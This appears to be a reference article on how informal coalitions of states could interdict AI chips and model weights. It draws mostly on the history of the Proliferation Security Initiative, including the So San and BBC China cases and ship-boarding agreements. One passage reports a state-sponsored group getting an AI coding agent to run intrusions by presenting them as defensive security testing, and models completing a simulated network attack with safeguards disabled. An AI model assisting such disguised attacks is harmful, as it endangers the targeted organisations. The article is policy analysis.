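# Informal coalitions of states and the interdiction of AI chips and model weights

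## Interdiction, informal coalitions and AI transfers

Interdiction means stopping a particular transfer before the goods reach someone a government does not want to have them. A customs officer can seize the contents of a container, an aviation authority can refuse passage to a cargo plane, and a ministry can reject an export application after learning who the real buyer is. States have long interdicted arms, drugs and parts for nuclear weapons. Since 2022 the United States, with some help from allies, has also tried to keep certain countries from getting the processors used to train and run leading artificial intelligence (AI) models and, more hesitantly, the trained models themselves. No international organisation polices transfers of either, so interdiction is left to states acting alone or in informal coalitions. How much such coalitions can achieve is an open question.

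### Interdiction and its neighbours

The Statement of Interdiction Principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative (2018) lists concrete methods. The initiative is a US-led effort, begun in 2003, to stop shipments linked to weapons of mass destruction. States that endorse the statement agree not to carry such cargoes themselves, to board and search suspect ships that fly their own flag, and to "seriously consider" letting other states board those ships too. They also agree to search suspect vessels in their own ports and waters, to make suspect aircraft land for inspection or refuse them passage in advance, and to inspect cargo that changes ships on their territory. Each of these measures applies to a particular cargo that someone has reason to suspect.

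Export licensing applies earlier than interdiction and covers whole classes of goods. An export control is a national rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to a foreign place or person, and the control list defines the items by technical thresholds. In January 2026 American officials moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China (Federal Register, 2026). An applicant must certify, among other things, that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received, that an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, and that the buyer will screen out unauthorised remote users. These checks work only if the exporter applies for a licence, which smugglers don't do. Ahlström, in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*,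 counts the interception of goods among the more robust measures for which support grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Licensing and interdiction overlap when a government refuses a licence for a deal because of intelligence about that deal. The Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* lists such a refusal among five interdictions that the United States disclosed in 2008. A European government denied an export licence for coolers that US intelligence believed were intended for Iran's nuclear programme.

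Sanctions forbid dealings with a state, company or person, often regardless of the goods involved. A blockade is much more drastic. Heintschel von Heinegg, in *Blockade*, defines it as a belligerent operation that keeps the vessels or aircraft of all nations from entering or leaving an enemy's ports or coast. The blockading power has to declare it, notify neutral states, apply it impartially and maintain enough force to make it effective. In 2008 Russian warships off Georgia kept arms out but did not bar all shipping. Heintschel von Heinegg classes this as contraband control, the interception of goods of military use on their way to an enemy, though many people called it a blockade.

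In practice these categories overlap. *Beyond the Blockaded Area*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, discusses American interceptions of Iranian oil in open waters far from the blockaded area. Many of the ships fly the flags of neutral states, and the United States often presents the operations as sanctions enforcement. The distinction matters for AI chips because, by Heintschel von Heinegg's account, a state that blockades another in peacetime either starts an armed conflict or needs the authority of the UN Security Council. A government that wants to stop a crate of servers without going to war must therefore find another legal basis, usually in its own customs and export law.

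### Coalitions with and without a treaty

An informal coalition is a group of states that coordinate by political commitment, with no binding treaty, secretariat or court. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is the standard example. Its founders called it "an activity not an organization", and the Arms Control Association notes that it has no secretariat or dedicated funding. Any state can join by endorsing a non-binding text. PSI creates no new law, so each participant acts under the powers it already has.

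A treaty body is an organisation set up by a binding agreement, with its own staff and powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, has a statute, a budget and inspectors, and it checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Those checks support the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states have renounced nuclear arms.

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, though several people have proposed one. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency together with a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members of the agreement would track their own most advanced chips and would not export large quantities of them to any state that fails the agency's safeguards. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further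 by requiring parties to give a technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. Parties would also keep a register of the chips in large clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Broken chips would count as working until the body had arranged to certify their destruction.

Informal coalitions are attractive because willing states can start quickly, without ratification or the consent of the states they mean to stop. However, no one can compel a member to act or demand to see what it has shipped.

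### Chips, weights and the fear of them

Advanced AI chips are processors fast enough to train or run leading models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which maintains the US control list, measures this speed with a score called total processing performance. The score is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do in a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. In the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a chip enters the strictest category at a score of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance per unit of silicon area is also high enough. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score near 15,800.

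Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers first write the architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The output is mostly meaningless until the model is trained, which involves running large quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output improves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason for guarding the weights rather than the code was that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and closed-weight if the developer keeps them on its own or contracted servers.

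A government may consider transfers of AI chips or model weights dangerous because they could aid foreign armed forces or weapons development. When the bureau restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it expected foreign armed forces to use advanced AI for faster decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also said the chips could improve calculations for designing and testing weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. In the 2025 framework, it cited an intelligence assessment that models could make such weapons easier for non-experts to develop, and gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and helps with troubleshooting.

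The weapons argument is a forecast, but the evidence on cyber-attack is firmer because attacks have happened. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how a group used Anthropic's AI coding agent against roughly thirty organisations in 2025. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators presented the work as defensive security testing and left an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical steps to the AI. Only a small number of intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check results by hand because the model had invented some of them. The tools have improved since. In a July 2026 assessment by the British and American governments, also described in the paper, the strongest closed models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten. The same attack would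 take a human expert about twenty hours. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get quite the same tool. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that real campaigns have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. This supports better basic security as much as controls on transfers.

Governments do not treat every transfer as a threat. Under the 2025 framework, companies based in eighteen partner countries and territories could generally have bought the best chips without a licence, if they certified that they would follow certain rules. The concern is who ends up with the goods, and in what quantity. (The Trump administration declined to enforce that framework and has since rescinded most of it.)

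### Three forms of transfer

AI chips are physical goods. A server containing them has a weight, a serial number and a bill of lading, passes through ports or airports, and can only be in one place at a time. Smugglers usually divert chips by making a sale that looks lawful and then sending the goods on to a prohibited user, often through a third country or a shell company.

Model weights are transferred by copying a file. Export lawyers call this an intangible transfer, a transfer of software or knowledge with no physical shipment. According to the framework, stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The owner still has the original, so nothing goes missing that would alert anyone to the theft.

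Remote access lets a user in one country use a chip or model in another over a network, without any transfer of hardware or weights. Most customers already use closed-weight models this way, and the 2025 framework did not restrict such use. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models.

A company that may not buy a server can still rent time on one, so remote access has become a concern of its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in November, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the United States would bring its controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence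 if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The licence still applies to the chips, so even this rule restricts remote users only through the hardware. But remote access is easier to stop than the use of a copied file, because it lasts only as long as the provider allows it.

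### Five conditions for stopping a transfer

An interdiction that works needs five things:

1. **Knowledge of the transfer.** Someone in a position to act has to learn of it in time, since nobody can stop what nobody has noticed.
2. **Physical or technical reach.** The goods or the data must pass through a place or a network where officials can get at them.
3. **Legal authority.** Without it, a court or the owner's government can make the officials give the goods back.
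4. **A willing state.** The state with the reach and the authority must want to use them, even when that costs it trade or the buyer's friendship.
5. **A lasting effect.** The buyer has to go without for long enough to matter, or the whole exercise has spent money and goodwill on nothing.

The list is this reference's own and does not appear in any treaty or statute. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) comes close to covering every condition except lasting effect. It calls on participants to exchange information quickly, commit resources to operations, strengthen their national laws and consider consenting to searches. PSI's drafters could perhaps take lasting effect for granted, because a missile part in a customs warehouse is out of the buyer's hands. A file can be copied, so seizing one copy may not keep it from the buyer.

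*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes a related argument about why governments regulate computing power at all. The argument rests on three properties that set computing power apart from data, algorithms and trained models. It is detectable, because training needs large sites that draw a lot of electricity; excludable, because sellers can refuse to supply chips; and quantifiable, because one can count operations. This seems right for chips in general, but a particular shipment can still evade controls. Ansari acknowledges that export controls alone provide no way to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, or prevent access through the cloud.

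A hypothetical shipment shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a dealer sells a hundred servers, each with eight H200s, to a company that promises to install them in a data centre in its own country. The company is a shell that has booked the servers onward to a firm in a country barred from receiving the chips, on a ship that will stop for two days at a port in a third country. Such a scheme is plausible. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded about $3 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China.

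A warning might come from a technician who visits the supposed data centre and finds a building without enough power to run a hundred servers. If the warning reaches the port while the ship is there, customs officers have two days to simply open the crates. Once the ship is on the high seas, other states normally need the consent of its flag state, where it is registered, to board it.

The port state's law must also let officers hold goods that are only passing through, and hold them for breaching another country's export rule. If the port state's control list leaves out servers of this kind, the officers may have to let the ship go. Even if the law is adequate, the government might let the ship go, for example because the buyer's country takes a third of the port state's exports. A failure at any one of these points is enough for the servers to reach the buyer.

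If the port state seizes the crates, the buyer loses 800 chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The seizure delays the buyer by a month if another shell company can place the same order next month, but the delay might be a year if chips are scarce and dealers have become afraid to sell. How long a seizure delays the buyer therefore depends as much on the chip market as on what the port state does.

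The same buyer could instead rent the 800 chips where they stand, which would put the data centre just over the American threshold for remote access. There would be no shipment to intercept, but the country that hosts the servers, or the company that runs them, could cut the customer off. Or, instead of acquiring the means to train a model, the buyer could have its agents steal the weights of a finished one and send the file abroad. In that case too, there may be no physical shipment to intercept. Even if an officer found the file on a drive, seizing it would not affect any other copies.

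Under a treaty like the 2025 draft, the countries involved would have had to notify an international body of the servers' journey two weeks in advance. Without such a treaty, the port state depends on a tip, its own law and its willingness to act. Which of the five conditions can willing states meet this way for chips, and which can they meet for weights?

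## The So San and the founding of the Proliferation Security Initiative

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) grew out of a case in which willing states met the first two of the five conditions, knowledge and reach, but lacked the legal authority to keep what they found.

### The boarding

American intelligence began tracking the So San, a North Korean freighter, shortly after it left port and believed it was carrying missiles. President Bush's press secretary said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002) that officials knew the ship was heading for the Middle East but not exactly where. Kerr, in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, infers that they were worried it was going to Iraq, though they did not say so. Washington did not ask North Korea or Yemen about the cargo beforehand, because anyone sending weapons to a hostile government would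 have been unlikely to admit it.

Washington turned to Spain, which then commanded Combined Task Force 150, a counterterrorism naval patrol off Arabia. The United States proposed using the patrol to stop the spread of weapons, and Spain agreed, according to Koch's *Proliferation Security Initiative: Origins and Evolution* (2012). On 9 December 2002 two Spanish naval vessels stopped the So San in the Arabian Sea, and Spanish sailors boarded it. The ship was flying no flag, and its name and nationality markings had been obscured. The crew at first claimed to be Cambodian, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *US seizes then releases missile shipment from North Korea to Yemen* (2002). Under some 40,000 sacks of cement, the searchers found 15 Scuds (Soviet-designed short-range ballistic missiles), 15 conventional warheads and missile fuel.

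In a letter of 11 December, Yemen protested at the seizure, said it had bought the missiles for defence and promised not to pass them on. Vice President Cheney spoke to Yemen's president by telephone, Secretary of State Powell spoke to its foreign minister, and the United States let the ship go. The missiles reached Yemen on 14 December. North Korea called the affair "unpardonable piracy".

Fleischer explained that the United States had authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment". No rule of international law forbade North Korea to sell Scuds or Yemen to buy them. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons do not ban conventionally armed missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime, in which supplier states coordinate limits on missile exports, is an informal arrangement, and neither country belonged to it.

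The legal gap was real, but the United States also had little wish to challenge it to take missiles from a partner. A journalist at the briefing objected that the United States had turned back Soviet ships bound for Cuba in 1962, although no law on missile exports existed then either. Fleischer replied that Yemen was a partner, and that missiles on their way to a rogue regime "would have been a different matter". Yemen had promised in 2001 and again in August 2002 to stop buying North Korean missiles, but it argued that the contracts were older than the promises. Washington had waived sanctions against Yemen that August, partly because of its help against terrorism. Friedman (2003) reports in *The Proliferation Security Initiative: The Legal Challenge* that the Spanish complained their sailors had risked their lives for nothing.

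### Who may stop a ship or an aircraft

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the jurisdiction of its flag state. The rule is much older than the convention, and the United States accepts it as customary law although it has never ratified the convention.

Under an exception called the right of visit, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship without asking the flag state if it has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting or a lack of nationality. Carrying weapons is not one of these grounds, so the Spanish relied on lack of nationality. Accounts of the So San's nationality still conflict. Heintschel von Heinegg, in *The Proliferation Security Initiative: Security vs. Freedom of Navigation?*, calls it Cambodian-registered. Nikitin (2018), in *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*,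 a report for the US Congress, calls it North Korean and says the boarding was legal because North Korea's registry had no ship of that name.

Even the search had a weaker legal basis than the White House suggested. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a policy paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Dunne (2013) argues that if the Spanish boarded the ship to establish its nationality, it is difficult to justify their searching the hold. Dunne used to head counter-proliferation policy at the British customs authority. The argument seems right to me, since the Spanish would have had no reason to look for registration papers under 40,000 sacks of cement.

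The United States still uses the right of visit. In June 2026 USINDOPACOM (2026), the American military command for the Indo-Pacific, announced that its forces had boarded the MT Davina, a stateless tanker under sanctions, in the Indian Ocean. The command presented the boarding as part of its campaign against ships that give material support to Iran. It was not a PSI operation, but the ground for boarding was the same as in 2002. American sanctions do not by themselves entitle the US Navy to board another country's ship on the high seas in peacetime, but a stateless ship has no country to object on its behalf. A smuggler can avoid being boarded on this ground by keeping the ship's registration in order.

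A coastal state has more power closer to land. It has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which can extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, but foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it. The convention lists twelve activities that make a passage no longer innocent, and carrying weapons of mass destruction is not one of them. Most states conclude they may not board a ship that is only passing through with such a cargo. A minority think a coastal state can pass a law allowing it. In port, customs officers can search and seize cargo under national law.

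The rules for aircraft are similar but include no right of visit. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each state has complete sovereignty over its airspace, so it can refuse a suspect flight permission to cross, or allow it to cross only if it lands for inspection. A state may also order a plane to land if it has reasonable grounds to think the flight has an improper purpose, but it must not endanger the people on board. Dunne finds no legal basis for a PSI interdiction in international airspace. PSI also does not cover government ships and planes. Nikitin gives the example of a Pakistani C-130 transport that picked up missile cargo in North Korea in the summer of 2002, months before the So San sailed.

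### The Statement of Interdiction Principles

President Bush announced the PSI in Kraków on 31 May 2003. Ten other states worked with the United States on its rules: Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. Heintschel von Heinegg writes that the participants seemed ready for a "proactive course of action" at a meeting in Brisbane, but settled on something far more cautious in Paris in September. The resulting Statement of Interdiction Principles consists of four commitments.

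The first is to take effective measures, alone or with others, against shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and of the means to make or deliver them, when the sender or recipient is a state, company or other group "of proliferation concern". The participants involved in a case decide who that is. PSI keeps no list of names, so they judge each cargo separately. (AI chips would presumably come within this commitment only if they were bound for such a weapons programme.)

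The second commitment is to exchange information rapidly, protect secrets that other states share, and set aside resources for interdiction. In practice, a government that wants a cargo stopped usually sends details of the sender or recipient so that the government it asks can decide for itself.

Under the third commitment, states review their own laws, strengthen them where necessary, and work to strengthen international law. This commitment comes closest to addressing the problem raised by the So San, but it gave no state new powers in the meantime.

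The fourth consists of six actions, which states promise only as far as national and international law allow. They will board and search suspect ships under their own flag, and seize what they find, on their own initiative or when another state shows good cause. They will also search suspect foreign ships in their own waters and in the contiguous zone, a belt beyond the territorial sea where a state may enforce its customs laws. They can make inspection a condition of entering or leaving port.

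The most important promise for the high seas is also the most weakly worded. States agree only to "seriously consider" letting other states board their ships. The promise to search foreign ships in a state's own waters is hard to reconcile with the right of innocent passage. A state that accepts the majority view of that right can keep the promise in port, but not against a ship that is only passing through its territorial sea.

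How the statement works in practice depends largely on the words "reasonably suspected", which it leaves undefined. Dunne explains that in several participating states the enforcement agency has to pay the costs of an interdiction if the cargo turns out to be lawful, which has made customs officers reluctant to look for suspect cargoes. In some states the agency will act only on evidence of an offence, a much higher standard than suspicion. Governments rarely consider these constraints when they endorse the principles.

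### An activity, not an organization

By 2019, 107 states had endorsed the statement, according to the Arms Control Association. China, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that had not when Nikitin wrote. States can help without endorsing it, and the United States has raised North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace directly with China.

PSI has no budget or staff, so each participant uses its own money and officials. Participants name a point of contact for interdiction requests, but most requests go through existing intelligence, diplomatic or police channels. A short handbook from December 2007 sets out a model plan for handling these requests. The nearest thing to a governing body is the Operational Experts Group, made up of 21 states that are supposed to be the most active. Its meetings usually last two days, and a senior official from the host country chairs them.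 Specialists in enforcement, intelligence, law and exercises meet separately and compare real cases. The group decides by consensus, and most of its decisions concern procedure, such as who may join it and where to meet next.

The rest of PSI's activity is largely practice, and participants held more than 85 exercises and workshops between 2003 and 2018. Many of the early exercises imitated the So San interdiction, with warships intercepting a suspect vessel on the high seas. Dunne considers this one of the least likely situations. He writes that the great majority of PSI interdictions involve containers of dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) waiting in a port for export or transfer to another ship. He prefers a 2012 tabletop exercise in Dubai, in which officials worked out how they would deal with one container, without any military forces. The US Navy led three of the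 four live exercises that year, which did little to change PSI's image as an American naval project.

Supporters regard PSI's loose structure as a strength. In 2009 President Obama said that efforts such as PSI should become "durable international institutions". The remark set off a debate, partly because the Bush administration had credited PSI's success to its not being an institution. By 2013 Dunne could find only one visible result, which was that the United States had become a "focal point" that coordinated schedules and information. The loose structure proved a drawback when the experts' group tried to pool the tools and training that interdiction requires. Most members came to the meetings, but few shared anything, and no one could require them to. How much PSI has stopped is contested.

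### Consent within two hours

The United States has gone further than the statement by signing ship-boarding agreements with individual flag states, the first with Liberia in February 2004. NBC News' *U.S. Navy can search Liberian ships for WMD* describes how that agreement works. If an American warship suspects that a Liberian-flagged freighter is carrying centrifuge parts, for example, the United States can ask Liberia to confirm that the ship is Liberian and, if it is, to permit the Americans to board it, search it and possibly detain the ship and its cargo. Liberia has two hours to reply.

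Nikitin describes such boarding agreements as typically giving the other side two hours to deny a boarding, so silence counts as consent. Without an agreement, the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction, and a boarding cannot go ahead if its registry does not reply. The United States still has to ask even when it has an agreement. Liberia's shipping registry stressed this when its agreement was announced, according to the Irish Examiner's *Pact frees US navy to search ships for terror weapons*, which put the number of ships covered at more than 2,000. Liberia has similar rights over suspect American ships, though it seems unlikely to use them.

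By 2010 the United States had signed eleven ship-boarding agreements. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands signed in 2004, Croatia, Cyprus and Belize in 2005, Malta and Mongolia in 2007, the Bahamas in 2008, and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010. The Panama agreement amended an existing arrangement for help from the US Coast Guard.

The way commercial ships are registered helps explain the choice of partners. More than 70 per cent fly the flag of a country other than their owner's, often to save on taxes and wages or to avoid regulation. Seafarers' unions call these flags of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are the three largest registries by tonnage. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004), more than half of the world's commercial fleet was open to such boardings,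 counting agreements from other PSI partners. Nikitin also cites a SIPRI study of reported sea shipments of narcotics, dual-use goods and destabilising military equipment over two decades. Ships under flags of convenience accounted for more than 70 per cent of these shipments. The five flags that appeared most often were Panama, Liberia, Belize, Malta and Honduras, and all but Honduras have signed a boarding agreement.

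The effect of the boarding agreements is much less clear. When Dunne wrote in 2013, there was no public information on how many boardings, if any, had taken place under them, and no other member of the experts' group had concluded such an agreement. They may deter smugglers from using the flags of states that signed them, but a smuggler can switch registries fairly easily. Nikitin adds that permission to board does not necessarily include permission to seize the cargo, which was the problem in 2002.

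### Resolution 1540 and the 2005 protocol

Two later changes in international law dealt with part of the gap. The first was Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004. It requires every state to have national controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. These must cover exports, re-exports, goods in transit and goods changing ships, as well as the financing and transport of such trade. Unlike the PSI statement, the resolution is binding, including on countries that have never endorsed PSI. It also applies to ports, where most interdictions happen and where an official who finds a suspect container needs a national law that makes the shipment an offence.

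But the resolution gave no state a right to board another's ships at sea. It also binds governments rather than companies or smugglers, so it has little effect where a parliament has not turned it into national law. And it might not have covered the So San's cargo. Under the resolution, a missile is a means of delivery only if it can carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and is "specially designed for such use". The So San carried Scuds with conventional warheads, sold by one government to another, and it is doubtful at best that they meet this definition.

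The second change was a 2005 protocol to the SUA (Suppression of Unlawful Acts) Convention, a 1988 treaty against violence at sea. States that ratify the protocol must help bring to justice people who ship biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The offences also cover shipping nuclear material that the shipper knows will be used outside international safeguards, and equipment for making or delivering such weapons if the shipper intends that use. The protocol also sets out a procedure, modelled on the American agreements, for boarding ships in international waters.

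The flag state still has to consent to the boarding. The tests of knowledge and intention make sense in a criminal law but are hard to meet at sea, where a boarding party may have only a crate of machine parts and a captain who says he knows nothing. Conventional missiles fall outside the offences unless someone means to use them to deliver one of the banned weapons. The protocol entered into force only in July 2010, and three years later some members of the PSI's experts' group had not signed it.

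Security Council sanctions on particular countries have given states more legal grounds to seize cargo. Dunne considers what would happen if the So San sailed again, this time openly under a Cambodian flag. The Spanish navy would ask Cambodia for permission to board and search. If Cambodia agreed, the Spanish could seize the missiles, provided they had reasonable grounds to think the cargo broke Cambodian law. Before the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, they would have had no international legal basis for the seizure. Even now, it would depend on whether Cambodia had written those sanctions into its own law. Cambodia has endorsed the PSI principles, but it is not among the eleven states with a boarding agreement, so a Spanish captain whose request went unanswered would have to wait.

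## The BBC China and the initiative's record since 2003

In early October 2003, ten months after the United States let the So San sail on, American and British officials warned Germany and Italy about the BBC China, a cargo ship on its way from Dubai to Libya. They believed it was carrying parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The United States helped to stop the ship, and the cargo never reached its buyer.

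### The diversion to Taranto

The parts came from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. According to Robert Joseph's *The Proliferation Security Initiative: A Model for Future International Collaboration* (2009), the network had made them at a secret factory in Malaysia and sent them through the United Arab Emirates. Joseph helped design the PSI as a Bush administration official, and his monograph draws on interviews with officials from several participating governments.

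After the BBC China passed through the Suez Canal, Germany instructed its owner to divert it to Taranto in southern Italy, according to Kaplan's briefing on the initiative for the Council on Foreign Relations. In Nikitin's account, the United States reportedly made the request directly to the German shipping company. Inspectors in Taranto found the centrifuge parts in the hold. No navy boarded the ship on the way, and a port was the obvious place to search it because stacked containers are very hard to open at sea.

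Accounts of the ship's nationality differ, as they do for the So San. Joseph calls the BBC China German-flagged, while Nikitin and Kaplan call it German-owned. If it flew another country's flag, Germany had no right to search it on the high seas, and the operation depended on a company agreeing to a government's request.

The seizure probably hurt Libya more by showing that its nuclear program had been discovered than by depriving it of parts. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said the seizure was critical in convincing Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, "that we knew what he was doing". In December 2003 Libya renounced its weapons of mass destruction and longer-range missiles. Khan confessed in public, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. In September 2004 authorities in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa moved against other members of the network.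 South African police seized 11 shipping containers of parts and documents for an enrichment plant.

Bolton thought the seizure played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. Valencia (2007), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative: A Glass Half-Full*, thinks the seizure most likely resulted from a separate effort to get Libya to disarm. If so, Libya was already under pressure when the ship reached Taranto, and the seizure may have hastened the decision more than caused it.

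### Who deserves the credit

Bush administration officials presented the BBC China as proof that PSI worked. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. But John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, said the following year that the operation was "separate" from PSI and came out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network, as Boese reports in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. A foreign official who knew the operation agreed that it was not part of PSI, but called it "in the spirit of PSI".

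The administration then retreated a little. On 31 May 2005 Rice, by now secretary of state, described PSI only as the "framework for action" in intercepting the ship. Her spokesman said that other efforts had contributed and that PSI had been at an early stage. Joseph continued to credit PSI. In July 2006 he said it had played a key role in stopping more than 30 shipments and gave the BBC China as his example, according to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure*. His 2009 monograph calls the BBC China case PSI's first interdiction and the one with the most profound effect.

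Wolf and Joseph disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Wolf does not seem to have wanted to disparage the initiative, since he called it "very important" if governments made it work. Joseph concedes that it is hard to say whether the seizure would have happened without PSI. His best evidence that PSI mattered is a January 2009 interview with a German official, who said that Berlin had not gone through any particular decision process because it had just committed itself to exactly this kind of action.

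That recollection is anonymous, was more than five years old at the time, and was reported by one of PSI's founders, but it bears directly on whether PSI made Germany more ready to act. Boese points out, however, that Germany had stopped such shipments before PSI existed. PSI probably saved some time in Berlin and Rome, but it did not reveal the cargo.

### Five disclosed cases

For years American officials gave few details of any other interdiction. In May 2008, at a Washington conference for PSI's fifth anniversary, they described five, which Boese details in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*.

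| Date | Goods | Destination | What governments did | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers usable in a heavy-water reactor programme | Iran | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip | National export control law |
| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates, reportedly usable in missile parts | Iran | A third country stopped the plates and returned them to the supplier country | Security Council Resolution 1696 |
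| February 2007 | Eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers, made in the United States | Syria | Port authorities inspected and seized the equipment and returned it to the United States | Not disclosed |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel | Iran | An Asian government sent the shipment back after its diversion to a port there | Security Council Resolution 1737 |
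| June 2007 | Suspected missile-related cargo on a Syrian plane due to fly to North Korea and back | Syria | A country on the route refused overflight after an American warning, and the flight did not take place | Security Council Resolution 1718 |

In the five cases, one government refused a licence, another closed its airspace, and officials stopped goods in transit in the other three, at least twice in a port. None involved a warship. This fits Dunne's account of PSI as mostly dealing with containers on a quay. However, the sample is small, and American officials chose it from what they said were dozens of cases. More dramatic operations may have stayed secret.

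The goods were mostly ordinary. At a briefing in June 2008, an American official said that most items in such deals are legal, and that buyers get them through front companies or false manifests. Another official called the end user "paramount". An inspector who opened a crate of humidity chambers or AI servers would learn little without knowing who had ordered them.

In three of the five cases the legal ground was a Security Council resolution from 2006. The Council had therefore done much to close the legal gap that led to the release of the So San's cargo, at least for missile and nuclear goods going to Iran or coming from North Korea. Boese notes that four of the five transactions conflicted with national or international law anyway, and concludes that nobody can know whether states would have worked together to stop them without PSI.

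### Official totals

Officials gave totals more readily than they described individual cases. On PSI's second anniversary, Rice said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on "11 successful efforts" in the previous nine months. In June 2006 Joseph cited roughly two dozen occasions in the year to April 2006, and a month later he cited more than 30 shipments. In May 2008 John Rood, the acting under secretary of state for arms control, claimed "dozens". The next year a former senior official told Joseph's team that there had been about 50.

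These figures are hard to compare. Rice's 11 covered nine months, but Valencia repeats it as the total since PSI began. The apparent fall in pace of more than half after the middle of 2006 in the later figures may reflect a change in definition, because the official who counted about 50 included only operations whose participants had consciously connected them with PSI.

Outsiders cannot check the totals, most obviously because of secrecy. Rood said that some countries find it easier to act if nobody publicises the result. American officials admitted in 2008 that even they did not know about every operation, because participants keep some from one another. In Arms Control Wonk's *PSI* (2005), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis tried to match Rice's 11 efforts to known events. He found nine, but could not tell whether the seizure behind one of them, an arrest in Taiwan, dated from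 2005 or 1999.

Even complete figures would need a baseline. States were interdicting such goods long before 2003, but no official has published a count for those years. As Nikitin points out, a rise after 2003 could come from more smuggling or better intelligence. Valencia thinks the claimed totals of 12 or 30 interdictions look rather poor beside the average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year in a Stanford database. The comparison is weak, though, because the official totals also include missile parts and chemicals.

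The definition of success was also loose. One American official at the 2008 briefing said it was when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". That would include the Syrian flight, which never took off, and a licence refusal that any exporting country might have issued on its own. Joseph argues that deterring a shipment is a success even without a physical interdiction. That seems fair for the Syrian flight, because a specific refusal came before the cancellation. It is much harder to count the shipments that smugglers never planned because they feared PSI.

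Officials also did not publish their failures. Lewis found one in a report by the German magazine Der Spiegel. In April 2005 a mobile crane left Hamburg on a ship called the Hual Africa, bound for an Iranian firm with reported links to the country's missile programme. The United States consulted other governments under PSI, but the crane reportedly reached Iran.

### North Korean ships

North Korean ships were among PSI's main targets, and their voyages drew enough attention to leave a public record. In August 2003, a few weeks before the Statement of Interdiction Principles, Taiwanese officials used a technical customs violation to board a North Korean freighter in port. They seized 158 barrels of phosphorus pentasulfide, which can be used to make chemical weapons. Jofi Joseph (2004), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative: Can Interdiction Stop Proliferation?*, compares the method to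 police stopping a suspect's car for a broken tail light. He does not think the seizure was a PSI operation, since Taiwan was not a core participant.

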